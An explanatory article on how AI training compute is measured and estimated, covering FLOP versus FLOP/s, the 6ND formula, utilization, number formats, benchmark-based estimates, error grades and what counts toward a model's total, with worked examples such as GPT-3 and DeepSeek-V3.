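# Training compute: how AI training budgets are measured and used in forecasts

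## What is training compute, and how does it differ from processor speed?

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. *Please Report Your Compute*, a viewpoint article in *Communications of the ACM*, puts the training compute of GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, at up to 3e25 FLOP, which is a 3 followed by 25 zeros. This is an outside estimate, since OpenAI has not published the figure. The same article gives 7e5 FLOP, or 700,000, for the Perceptron, a simple neural network from 1958.

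Forecasters extrapolate from these totals, and regulators can use them to set thresholds, partly because a developer can work out the total before anyone has tested the finished model's capabilities. The word "compute" has several meanings, however. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, use it for computing resources in general, and they note that others use it for processor speed or for the chips themselves. Training compute differs from all three because it is a quantity that a developer uses up over a training run, as a car uses up fuel over a journey.

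### What happens during training

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, and these strengths make up most of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of parameters or more. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Before training, the parameters are more or less random, so the predictions are too.

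Training improves the predictions by small corrections, repeated a great many times. The software runs a batch of text through the network (the forward pass) and compares the predicted probabilities with the tokens that in fact came next. It then works back through the layers to calculate how a slight change in each parameter would have changed the error (the backward pass), shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to the next batch. The name for the error is the loss:

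loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens predicted and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that appeared in position i. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and one that always gave it one half would have a loss of about 0.69. The loss cannot reach zero on real text, because nobody can predict every next token with certainty. Some papers call this loss log-perplexity.

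Almost all of this work is multiplying numbers by parameters and adding the results, so a count of operations describes it well. The count rises with the amount of text and with the size of the model, since a larger model uses more parameters in each prediction.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge dataset. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Post-training then shapes the model for use. The developer may continue training it on chosen examples, or may use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and software rewards the ones that people prefer or that a program can verify. The finished model also performs arithmetic each time it replies to a user, but this is called inference and does not count towards the training total.

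### A count and a speed

A chip's speed is the number of operations it gets through in a second, in FLOP/s. The two quantities stand in a simple relation:

total FLOP = sustained speed in FLOP/s × time in seconds

For a cluster, the sustained speed is the number of chips times the speed that each one keeps up. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that each sustain 4e14 FLOP/s, and runs them for 100 days. (The figure is about 40% of the rated 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU; that percentage is the run's utilization.) A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is

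10,000 × 4e14 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5e25 FLOP.

A second developer has 100,000 of the same chips and runs them for ten days:

100,000 × 4e14 × 10 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5e25 FLOP.

The second cluster is ten times as fast, but both training runs use the same amount of compute. If both developers used the same data and the same recipe, their models should be about equally good, though the faster cluster would finish three months sooner. The example slightly overstates the larger cluster's speed, because chips in a bigger network tend to spend more time waiting for data from one another, which lowers each chip's sustained speed.

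Dividing a training compute budget by processing speed gives the time the run requires. At 4e14 FLOP/s, a run of 5e26 FLOP would take one chip 1.25e12 seconds, or about 40,000 years. With 100,000 chips, it takes about 145 days. (The single-chip figure is hypothetical, since a model of that size would not fit in one chip's memory.) In practice, a very large total requires a very fast cluster, because nobody waits decades for a model. This is probably the source of much of the confusion between speed and total compute. But a fast cluster does not necessarily produce a large total, since it may run for only a week or spend its time on something else.

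The spelling of the abbreviations adds to the confusion. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a practitioner's guide to compute accounting, describes a common convention in which "FLOPs" with a small s is the plural of the count and "FLOPS" with a capital S is the speed. Many writers ignore the distinction, and the two terms sound the same in speech. In *FLOPS vs FLOPS/sec from PETSc -log_summary*, Desai (2017) asked the mailing list of a numerical software package why its output had separate columns for "FLOPS" and "FLOPS/sec". A developer replied that "FLOPS" there stood for the count. He conceded that this was confusing but pointed out that nobody says a calculation took "500 FLOP".

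*Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes writing FLOP for the number of operations, in the singular like other units (5 m, 5 V), and FLOP/s for the speed. One commenter doubted that the abbreviation causes much of the confusion. Another, who compiled training compute figures, had often seen readers mistake them for a measure of performance, and attributed this partly to people not knowing what they were measuring.

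The same discussion includes a good example of the mistake. Someone in an online AI research community had written that the human brain uses about 1e16 "flops" and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 1e23 "flops" to train, ten million times more. He concluded that enough compute for human-level AI already existed. But the brain figure, itself a rough guess, is a speed in operations per second, while the GPT-3 figure is a total number of operations. Dividing the total by the speed gives ten million seconds, so on those numbers, GPT-3's training took as much arithmetic as a brain does in about 116 days.

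### Number formats

A chip has a different speed for each number format, which is a way of storing a number in a fixed quantity of bits. A 64-bit number (FP64) carries about 16 significant digits, a 32-bit number (FP32) about seven, and a 16-bit number about three. Eight bits allow only 256 distinct values. Physicists simulating a nuclear explosion want the 64-bit format. Neural networks work with much less precise numbers, which take less memory and circuitry, so AI developers have moved steadily towards shorter formats.

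Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, finds that chips run on average about 11 times faster in 16-bit arithmetic than in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, if the 16-bit work goes through tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying whole blocks of numbers. For 8-bit integers the speedup is about 13 times. The range can be even wider for a single computer. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) lists Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, at 317 petaflop/s (3.17e17 FLOP/s) in 64-bit arithmetic, 20 exaflop/s (2e19) in 8-bit and 40 exaflop/s in 4-bit, which is about 126 times the 64-bit speed.

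A compute total counts one multiplication as one FLOP whether the numbers have 32 bits or 8, so two runs with equal totals can need quite different amounts of chip time. For that reason, *Please Report Your Compute* asks researchers to state the number format along with the FLOP. (Strictly, arithmetic on 8-bit integers is not floating-point, so careful writers say "operations" instead.) Totals also depend on the counting convention, because chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts this instruction as two FLOP, as chip makers do in their specifications, but some measuring software counts it as one, which halves the total.

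### Other units for the same run

News reports and company statements seldom give training compute in FLOP, and instead give chip-hours, the number of chips, megawatts or money. Here are the two imaginary runs from above in each of these measures. The power figures use a world average explained below, and the dollar figures assume an illustrative rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Unit | 10,000 chips, 100 days | 100,000 chips, 10 days | What it measures |
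|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 3.5e25 | 3.5e25 | Arithmetic performed |
| Petaflop/s-days | 400,000 | 400,000 | Arithmetic performed |
| GPU-hours | 24 million | 24 million | Time on chips |
| H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 | Rated speed of the hardware |
| Megawatts | about 7 | about 67 | Rate of electricity use |
| Dollars | 48 million | 48 million | Price of renting the chips |

Only the petaflop/s-day converts to FLOP without further information. It is the work a machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s does in a day, or 8.64e19 FLOP. Epoch AI rounds this to 1e20, which is about 16% too high but fine for a rough comparison.

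GPU-hours and GPU-days don't account for how fast the GPU is. Epoch AI likens them to measuring a journey in "travel-days" without saying whether the traveller walked or drove. Its example is OpenAI's Image GPT, which took about 2,500 GPU-days on Nvidia's V100, an older chip. The V100's rated 16-bit speed is 1.25e14 FLOP/s, and Epoch AI assumes that the run achieved 30% of it, for a total of 8.1e21 FLOP. The same 2,500 GPU-days on chips sustaining 4e14 FLOP/s would come to 8.6e22 FLOP, more than ten times as much. *Please Report Your Compute* says that training time plus the type of hardware is "not an acceptable substitute" for the total.

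An H100-equivalent is a quantity of hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* converts every kind of AI chip into H100s by its peak speed in 8-bit operations, and estimates that the world's stock has passed 15 million H100-equivalents. The unit is useful for adding up chips from different makers, but it doesn't account for memory, the links between chips, or how long the chips run. It also doesn't separate training from other uses. The H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* attributes to each developer cover research, training and inference together. Calculating a training total from such a figure requires knowing what share of the chips was used for the training run, for how long, and at what fraction of their rated speed.

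Megawatts are also a rate. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 0.7 kilowatts each. That average includes many newer chips that do more work per watt, so a cluster of only H100s would draw more power than the table shows. In the example, both runs consume about 16,000 megawatt-hours, but the short run needs a power supply ten times as large. That difference matters a great deal to anyone planning a data centre, but it doesn't affect the training compute.

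The dollar cost of training depends on the year, the contract and what the sum covers. The same 24 million GPU-hours cost $48 million at $2 an hour and $72 million at $3, though the number of operations is the same. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, but that includes data and specialised staff, so dividing it by the price of a GPU-hour would overstate the compute.

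### Specification sheets, rankings and budgets

A manufacturer's specification sheet gives the speed a chip could reach if every circuit were always busy. No training run reaches that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The sheet lists a separate speed for each number format, so the reader has to use the one that matches the training run. Some of the listed speeds also assume "sparsity", or skipping zeros, which inflates the figure. Epoch AI notes that, on Nvidia's A100, sparsity matters only for inference.

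The TOP500 ranks supercomputers twice a year by measured speed, but on a different task from AI training. Its main benchmark has each machine solve a very large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reported that LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflop/s, about 80% of its theoretical peak. It kept first place in November. In a companion test that allows shorter number formats, and so comes closer to AI work, LineShine reached 7.92 exaflop/s and fourth place, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026). The gain is modest because the machine relies on general-purpose processors and has no accelerators for low-precision arithmetic. If LineShine could sustain that second score in training, which the benchmark does not establish, a 5e26 FLOP run would take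 two years, compared with 145 days on the 100,000 chips in the earlier example.

Most of the largest AI machines are not on the list. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) reports that most of the big cloud companies do not submit theirs. It quotes Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, who thinks LineShine would not make the top five if they did. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) gives Epoch AI's count of about 2.1 million H100-equivalents combined at the two largest AI sites Epoch tracks, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene.

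A training budget is the number of FLOP that a developer decides to use to train one model. A site with a million H100-equivalents, each sustaining 4e14 FLOP/s, could perform 5e26 FLOP in about two weeks. But its owner may also use the chips to answer customers' questions or run hundreds of small experiments, and no ranking or chip count shows how the owner divides them among these uses.

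## How is the total for a training run calculated?

Developers and outside researchers nearly always calculate a run's training compute instead of measuring it. They can calculate the number of operations from the model's parameter count and the amount of training text, or multiply the number of chips by the length of the run and the speed the chips probably sustained. If a developer has published too little for either method, outside researchers can still estimate the total from the finished model's benchmark scores, though the result is much rougher.

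### Counting the operations

Many layers of a large language model turn one list of numbers per token into another, using one parameter for each pairing of an input number with an output number. To process a token, the chip multiplies each parameter by its input number and adds the product to the running sum for its output number, which makes two FLOP per parameter. GPT-3, for example, has layers that turn 12,288 numbers into 49,152. Each of these has about 604 million parameters and needs about 1.2 billion FLOP per token. Such layers hold nearly all the parameters of a large language model, so *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022), a paper on running Google's language models, puts the forward pass of a model with N parameters at 2N FLOP per token.

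The backward pass does two calculations in each layer. One finds how the error would change with each parameter. The other finds how the error would change with each number that came into the layer, because the layer before it needs this to work out its own corrections. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N FLOP per token. For D training tokens, the total is

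C ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND

where C is the training compute. The formula is slightly too high for the first layer, which has no layer before it and can skip one of the two backward calculations. It also leaves out the arithmetic of changing the parameters. That hardly matters, because the software changes them only once per batch, and a batch for GPT-3 held 3.2 million tokens.

For Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn checked the ratio of backward to forward work in 13 image-recognition networks using a profiler, a program that logs the operations a chip performs. The ratio was close to 2:1 for most of them. Some operations had a ratio of 1:1, but they made up a tiny part of the work.

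GPT-3's total is easy to calculate because OpenAI disclosed both inputs, 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11 = 3.15e23 FLOP

OpenAI's own figure is 3.14e23 FLOP, because it used the unrounded parameter count of 174.6 billion. OpenAI calculated this total the same way, rather than measuring it on the machines, by counting two FLOP per parameter in the forward pass and multiplying by three to include the backward pass.

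The formula is still standard. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses it to calculate totals for a table of open models. One of them is Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its total is 8.6e23 FLOP, nearly three times GPT-3's, although GPT-3 has more than forty times as many parameters.

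### Where 6ND needs adjusting

D is the number of tokens the model processes, which can be larger or smaller than the number in the dataset. GPT-3's sources held about 499 billion tokens, but OpenAI sampled them unevenly. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times and less than half of the large web crawl. Using 499 billion for D would give 5.2e23 FLOP, which is two thirds too high. Conversely, training on a dataset of one trillion tokens four times gives a D of four trillion. If a paper gives no token count, multiplying the number of training steps by the number of tokens in each batch gives D.

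Counting every parameter in N can also make the estimate too high. A language model begins by looking up each token in a table of numbers, the input embedding, whose entries are parameters even though looking them up takes no arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, works through the original transformer, the 2017 network from which today's language models descend. Adding up the compute for each layer gives 7.0e18 FLOP. Using all 213 million parameters in 6ND gives 9.6e18, nearly 40% more, and leaving the embedding tables out of N removes most of the difference. In a model the size of GPT-3, the table holds less than 1% of the parameters, so most people ignore the error.

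**Attention.** Language models also have a step called attention, in which the model compares each token with other tokens in the same text and combines information from them. The comparisons multiply numbers computed from one token by numbers computed from another. No parameters take part, so 6ND misses this work. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) adds a term for it:

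FLOP per token = 6N + 12 × L × W × T

L is the number of layers, W is the width of the model (how many numbers it keeps for each token) and T is the number of tokens in the text. For GPT-3, with 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and texts of 2,048 tokens, the extra term is 2.9e10 FLOP. The 6N term is 1.05e12, so attention adds less than 3%. The true figure is slightly lower, because half of GPT-3's attention layers use only part of the text.

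The extra term grows with the length of the text. With GPT-3's dimensions, it would add 44% to the 6N term at 32,768 tokens and equal it at about 74,000. These figures assume that the chip compares every token with the whole text. A language model only needs to compare each token with earlier ones, so software that skips the other comparisons cuts the extra term by about half. Developers usually keep long texts for a later, shorter stage of training, which limits the effect on the total. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts this part of attention at about 2% of pretraining compute for its model, in which tokens attend only to others from the same document.

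Attention also matters less in wider models, because the number of parameters grows with the square of the width, while the attention term grows only in proportion to the width. The same calculation gives 30% for the smallest model in the GPT-3 family, which has 125 million parameters and the same text length. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) considered sparse attention, which skips some of the comparisons, for a model of more than 100 billion parameters and concluded that the savings would be negligible.

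**Mixture-of-experts models.** Many recent models have layers divided into blocks called "experts" and send each token through only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N should be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Using the total would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 18. This is probably the most damaging mistake in using the formula, and it is easy to make because developers tend to advertise the total.

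The coefficient depends on the model's design. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the training emissions of thousands of open models, gives 5 to 8 as the usual range, uses 6 by default, and allows up to 12 in an appendix. It uses 7 for encoder-decoder models, in which one half of the network reads the input and the other half writes the output. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper effectively uses 3 for these models, reasoning that each token passes through only half of the parameters. An estimator therefore has to know what a paper means by "tokens" as well as what kind of model it describes.

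The formula can fail for models other than language models. An image network may apply the same few parameters at thousands of positions in a picture. A layer with 2,000 parameters applied at 40,000 positions does 80,000 FLOP per parameter in the forward pass, instead of two. Epoch AI recommends counting connections instead of parameters in such cases. CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, have one network for pictures and another for captions. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) tested a well-known method that assumes 6ND to predict the best model size for a given compute budget. The method worked for ordinary language models but failed for CLIP models.

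### Multiplying chips by time

The other calculation needs no knowledge of the model:

C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

The first three inputs are easy to determine if the developer has disclosed the hardware, the running time and the number format. Otherwise, estimators fill in missing details from context. For example, Epoch AI assumes that a Google model was trained on Google's own chips of the period, and that most models from before 2019 used 32-bit numbers. Such gaps are common. Wang and colleagues looked at 5,227 widely downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, and found the type of GPU for 18% of them and the training hours for 3%.

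Utilization is the difficult input, and it has two versions. The one in general use, model FLOP utilization, comes from Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. To calculate it, an engineer first divides the cluster's peak speed by the FLOP each token requires, using the formula with the attention term. This gives the number of tokens per second the cluster could process at peak speed. Utilization is the actual number of tokens per second divided by this maximum. For example, a thousand Nvidia A100s have a combined peak of 3.12e17 FLOP/s and could in principle train GPT-3 at about 289,000 tokens per second. If they process 116,000, the utilization is 40%.

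Hardware FLOP utilization counts all the arithmetic the chips do, including calculations they repeat. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. Storing all of them can take more memory than the chips have, so the software often discards some and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them. Model FLOP utilization excludes this repeated arithmetic because it doesn't train the model on any more text.

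In the extreme case, the software repeats the whole forward pass, and the chips perform 8N FLOP per token instead of 6N. A run with a model utilization of 30% then has a hardware utilization of 40%. An estimator has to use model utilization to get a total comparable with 6ND. In this example, using hardware utilization would make the total a third too high. From here on, "utilization" means model FLOP utilization.

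### What utilization to expect

Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large distributed runs at 30% to 50%. In an earlier estimation guide, it suggested 30% for large language models and cited 25% for GPT-3 and 43% to 52% for a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that was trying to maximize utilization.

Hobbhahn's profiler tests gave higher numbers, between 30% and 75% for most of the 13 networks. But he ran small image models on one P100, an older Nvidia GPU, which never had to wait for another chip. The tests are more useful as evidence of how hard measurement is. The profiler counted a single operation in one network 16 times and missed others. Two networks appeared to use less than 4% of the chip, and Hobbhahn thought this was most likely because the profiler had miscounted a type of layer that both contain. Epoch AI tried several profilers and found none that met its requirements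 for training runs, which is one reason people rely on formulas.

Some recent runs fall well below the usual range. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady pretraining on Nvidia's B300, a much faster chip than the H100. Restarts brought the average down to 18%, and the figure was 13.7% in a later stage with texts of 32,000 tokens. The calculation leaves out the attention term, so part of that last drop may come from uncounted arithmetic. Assuming 40% for Beam's pretraining would overestimate its compute by a factor of about two.

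Mixture-of-experts models tend to have low utilization, because the experts sit on different chips and tokens have to travel between them. In a Meta measurement that Wang and colleagues collected, A100s sustained 1.6e14 FLOP/s each on an ordinary model and 1.15e14 on a mixture of experts. Wang and colleagues multiply their estimates for mixture-of-experts models by 1.5 to allow for this overhead. That makes sense for electricity and emissions, which were their subject, but it would be a mistake in a FLOP total, because a chip that is waiting uses power but does no arithmetic.

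Published figures also differ in method. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a set of tests for AI training and inference systems, always divides by the chip's 16-bit peak, but on Google's chips it counts only the time when model operations are running, so idle periods don't lower the result.

### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) discloses enough to compare the two calculations. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives

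6 × 3.7e10 × 1.48e13 ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP,

or about ten times the compute of GPT-3. The true number is probably a little higher, since this leaves out attention and an extra module that learned to predict a further token ahead.

The same report puts pretraining at 2.664 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That is 9.59e9 GPU-seconds. The next input is the H800's peak speed, on which sources differ. The H800's main difference from the H100 is its slower connections to other chips, so one option is to use the H100's 16-bit peak of 9.89e14 FLOP/s. Wang and colleagues list 8.0e14 for the H800. With the first peak and a typical utilization of 40%, the hardware method gives

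9.59e9 × 9.89e14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.8e24 FLOP.

With the second, it gives 3.1e24. The operation count lies between the two results, which is good agreement for a method that uses neither the model's size nor its training data. Varying the assumed utilization across Epoch AI's range of 30% to 50% would give results from 2.3e24 to 4.7e24.

Because the operation count doesn't depend on utilization, it can also be used to calculate DeepSeek's utilization. Dividing 3.3e24 FLOP by 9.59e9 GPU-seconds gives a sustained speed of 3.4e14 FLOP/s per chip, which is 35% of the higher 16-bit peak and 43% of the lower one.

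DeepSeek, however, did most of its matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. Measured against the 8-bit peak, the same run has half the utilization:

| Assumed peak of the H800 | Implied utilization | Total if the estimator assumes 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 9.89e14 FLOP/s (16-bit, as for the H100) | 35% | 3.8e24 FLOP |
| 8.0e14 FLOP/s (16-bit, Wang and colleagues) | 43% | 3.1e24 FLOP |
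| 1.98e15 FLOP/s (8-bit, twice the first) | 17% | 7.6e24 FLOP |
| 1.6e15 FLOP/s (8-bit, twice the second) | 21% | 6.1e24 FLOP |

The chips did the same work in every row. DeepSeek kept attention and some other operations in more precise formats, so the run's real peak was somewhere between the 8-bit and 16-bit figures. The rule of thumb of 30% to 50% utilization comes from runs measured against the 16-bit peak. An estimator who multiplies the 8-bit peak by 40% because DeepSeek trained in 8-bit will therefore get roughly double the right answer.

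### Working backwards from benchmark scores

For many closed models, the developer discloses neither the parameter and token counts nor the number of chips and hours used. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimates the compute of these models from their scores. It collects benchmark results for models whose training compute it already knows, such as Meta's Llama 3 family, and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score. Repeating this over many benchmarks makes the estimate steadier, and leaving some results out of the fit shows whether the method can recover them. Finally, Epoch AI adjusts the estimate using anything it knows about the developer's chips.

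The curve gives the compute that a typical developer would have needed for that score. A developer with better data or algorithms needs less, so the curve overestimates the compute its model used. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curve only to models of similar efficiency. To estimate the leading models of 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as Llama 3. But secretive developers are often among the leaders, and outsiders can't check how efficient their methods are.

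Compute estimates based on benchmark scores are also more sensitive to errors in the score near the top of the scale than in the middle. Suppose the score s, as a fraction of full marks, follows the standard S-curve in the logarithm of compute. The curve's slope is then proportional to s × (1 − s), which is 0.25 at a score of 50% but only 0.0475 at 95%. An error of one percentage point therefore shifts the estimate of log compute about five times as far at 95% as at 50%. Benchmarks on which the best models score close to full marks are thus of little use for estimating the compute of those models, which are the ones people most want to know about.

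An estimate of this kind also cannot be used as evidence about how well compute predicts capability, because it assumes a relationship between the two. Epoch AI marks these estimates in its database so that researchers can exclude them from studies of that relationship.

A related approach uses comparable models. The estimator chooses plausible ranges for cluster size and run length, based on what similar developers did at the time, and enters them into the hardware formula.

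### The size of the errors

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of several models by both operation count and hardware, and the two results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. This agreement is encouraging, but the comparison covered only models whose developers had published enough for both calculations. Epoch AI prefers the operation count when it can use either method, because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilization.

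For its database, Epoch AI sorts records into three grades, each with a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten:

| Grade | Range | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | The developer reported the figure or every input, or only utilization is missing |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | Some important detail is ambiguous |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

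A missing utilization figure adds little error by itself. If utilization is actually between 30% and 50%, a guess of 40% is off by at most a third. A missing number format can cause a larger error. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one V100 but didn't report the format, and Epoch AI estimates that this alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

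Errors in the inputs multiply, though they are seldom all in the same direction. Suppose an estimate could be off by a factor of 2 for the number of chips, 1.5 for the length of the run and 1.3 for utilization. If all three inputs were too high by those factors, the total would be too high by a factor of 3.9. If the errors are independent, the usual rule for combining them gives a factor of about 2.3. Most of that uncertainty comes from the number of chips, so a better figure for utilization won't help much if the chip count is based on a rumour.

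Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, for which it had only secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. Applying a factor of 31 either way to the 3e25 FLOP quoted earlier for that model gives a range from about 1e24, less than a third of DeepSeek-V3's total, to about 9e26. The uncertainty about GPT-4's compute may well be smaller, because Epoch AI gives each model a single grade for compute, parameters and dataset size together, based on the least certain of the recorded values.

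## What counts towards the total, and who reports it?

The formula 6ND gives the compute of one training run. Before releasing a model, a developer also trains trial versions, starts runs it later abandons, uses other models to generate training data, and trains the pretrained model further with reinforcement learning. Researchers and lawmakers disagree about which of these count as "training compute", and the choice can change a model's total by a factor of ten.

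### What a total might include

Every definition includes the final pretraining run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting only that run. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate compute to loss, use pretraining compute, so there is no equally good basis for predicting performance from a total that includes more. Fine-tuning also added little compute when they wrote, usually around 1% of the pretraining amount and at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Companies also fine-tune the same pretrained model repeatedly, often without the original developer's involvement, so each version would need a new count.

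The point about size is weaker now because of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates the answers it trains on. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or 2N FLOP, and training on it takes the usual 6N. If the model trains once on every token it generates, generation adds a third to the training compute. If only one answer in four is kept, generation takes 8N FLOP for every token the model trains on, and a count that omits generation misses more than half of the total compute.

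In a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training, the post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length, was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Such growth can't go on for long. If reasoning training uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, one more tenfold increase makes the two equal, and after that the whole budget would have to grow at the same pace. Even so, estimators can no longer assume that post-training compute is small enough to ignore.

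Reinforcement learning often needs a second model, the reward model, to score the answers. Developers use compute to train it and to run it on possibly millions of answers.

Synthetic data is training text that another model has written. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, generating this data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, though Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case. It is getting harder to say what counts as synthetic data. Moonshot, a Chinese company, used models to build practice environments for its Kimi K2 model, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also use models to filter and rewrite text that people wrote.

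In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" from the scores the teacher gives to all the possible next tokens, so the teacher has to run a forward pass over the text. If the student has N parameters and the teacher has four times as many, the teacher's pass takes 2 × 4N = 8N FLOP per token and the student's training takes 6N. The teacher's pass therefore accounts for most of the compute, even without counting the teacher's own training. Epoch AI illustrates the benefit with DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute budget.

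Failed runs and research experiments don't contribute directly to the finished model's parameters, but the developer learns from them how to train the model.

### One model, three totals

Suppose a developer releases a model with 100 billion active parameters, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. A model with 400 billion active parameters generated 3 trillion of those tokens. During reinforcement learning, the new model generated 2 trillion tokens and learned from all of them. The developer also abandoned an earlier attempt a third of the way through and ran many experiments.

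| Activity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining | 6 × 1e11 × 1.5e13 | 9.0e24 |
| Reinforcement learning, writing | 2 × 1e11 × 2e12 | 4e23 |
| Reinforcement learning, learning | 6 × 1e11 × 2e12 | 1.2e24 |
| Writing synthetic data | 2 × 4e11 × 3e12 | 2.4e24 |
| Abandoned run | one third of 9.0e24 | 3.0e24 |
| Experiments and unreleased models | assumed | 8.4e25 |

Pretraining alone used 9.0e24 FLOP. Adding the reinforcement learning and synthetic data brings the total to 1.3e25, which covers everything that directly shaped the released model. The whole research programme used 1.0e26, or eleven times the pretraining figure. The European Union's main legal threshold is 1e25, so the model in this example is below it if the developer counts only pretraining and above it on either of the broader counts.

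None of these totals includes the training of the 400-billion-parameter model. If that model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training took 4.8e25 FLOP, nearly four times the 1.3e25. But the developer may use it to write data for several smaller models, and adding its full training compute to each one's total would count that compute several times.

The best rule depends on the question. Someone comparing two finished models probably wants the compute used to train them, while someone asking how much compute it takes to develop such a model also needs to include the research programme. Comparing one developer's pretraining figure with another's total research compute is a serious mistake.

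### Experiments and final runs

The assumption that experiments take most of the compute is realistic. Epoch AI broke down OpenAI's 2024 spending using figures that The Information and The New York Times obtained from investor documents. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute "amortized", or spread in the accounts, over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion for research and training together.

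Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. It put the total at roughly $500 million, or 10% of the $5 billion. The other $4.5 billion, about two thirds of OpenAI's total compute spending that year, went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The leaked figures don't show how much went to each.

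The inputs are uncertain. OpenAI prepared the documents in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections, and Epoch AI's range for the video model Sora Turbo runs from 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP. But the final runs remain a small share of the research and training bill under different assumptions. If they cost twice the estimate, they would be a fifth of the bill. If OpenAI's research compute was $1 billion instead of $2 billion, their share would rise to 12.5%.

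Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared that spending with the estimated cost of the final runs. They converted each model's FLOP into chip-hours, assuming a utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining, and then into dollars at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing new values from these ranges each time.

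| Developer | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share to 12.2%. That figure is too low because the total still includes the research that went into Hailuo.

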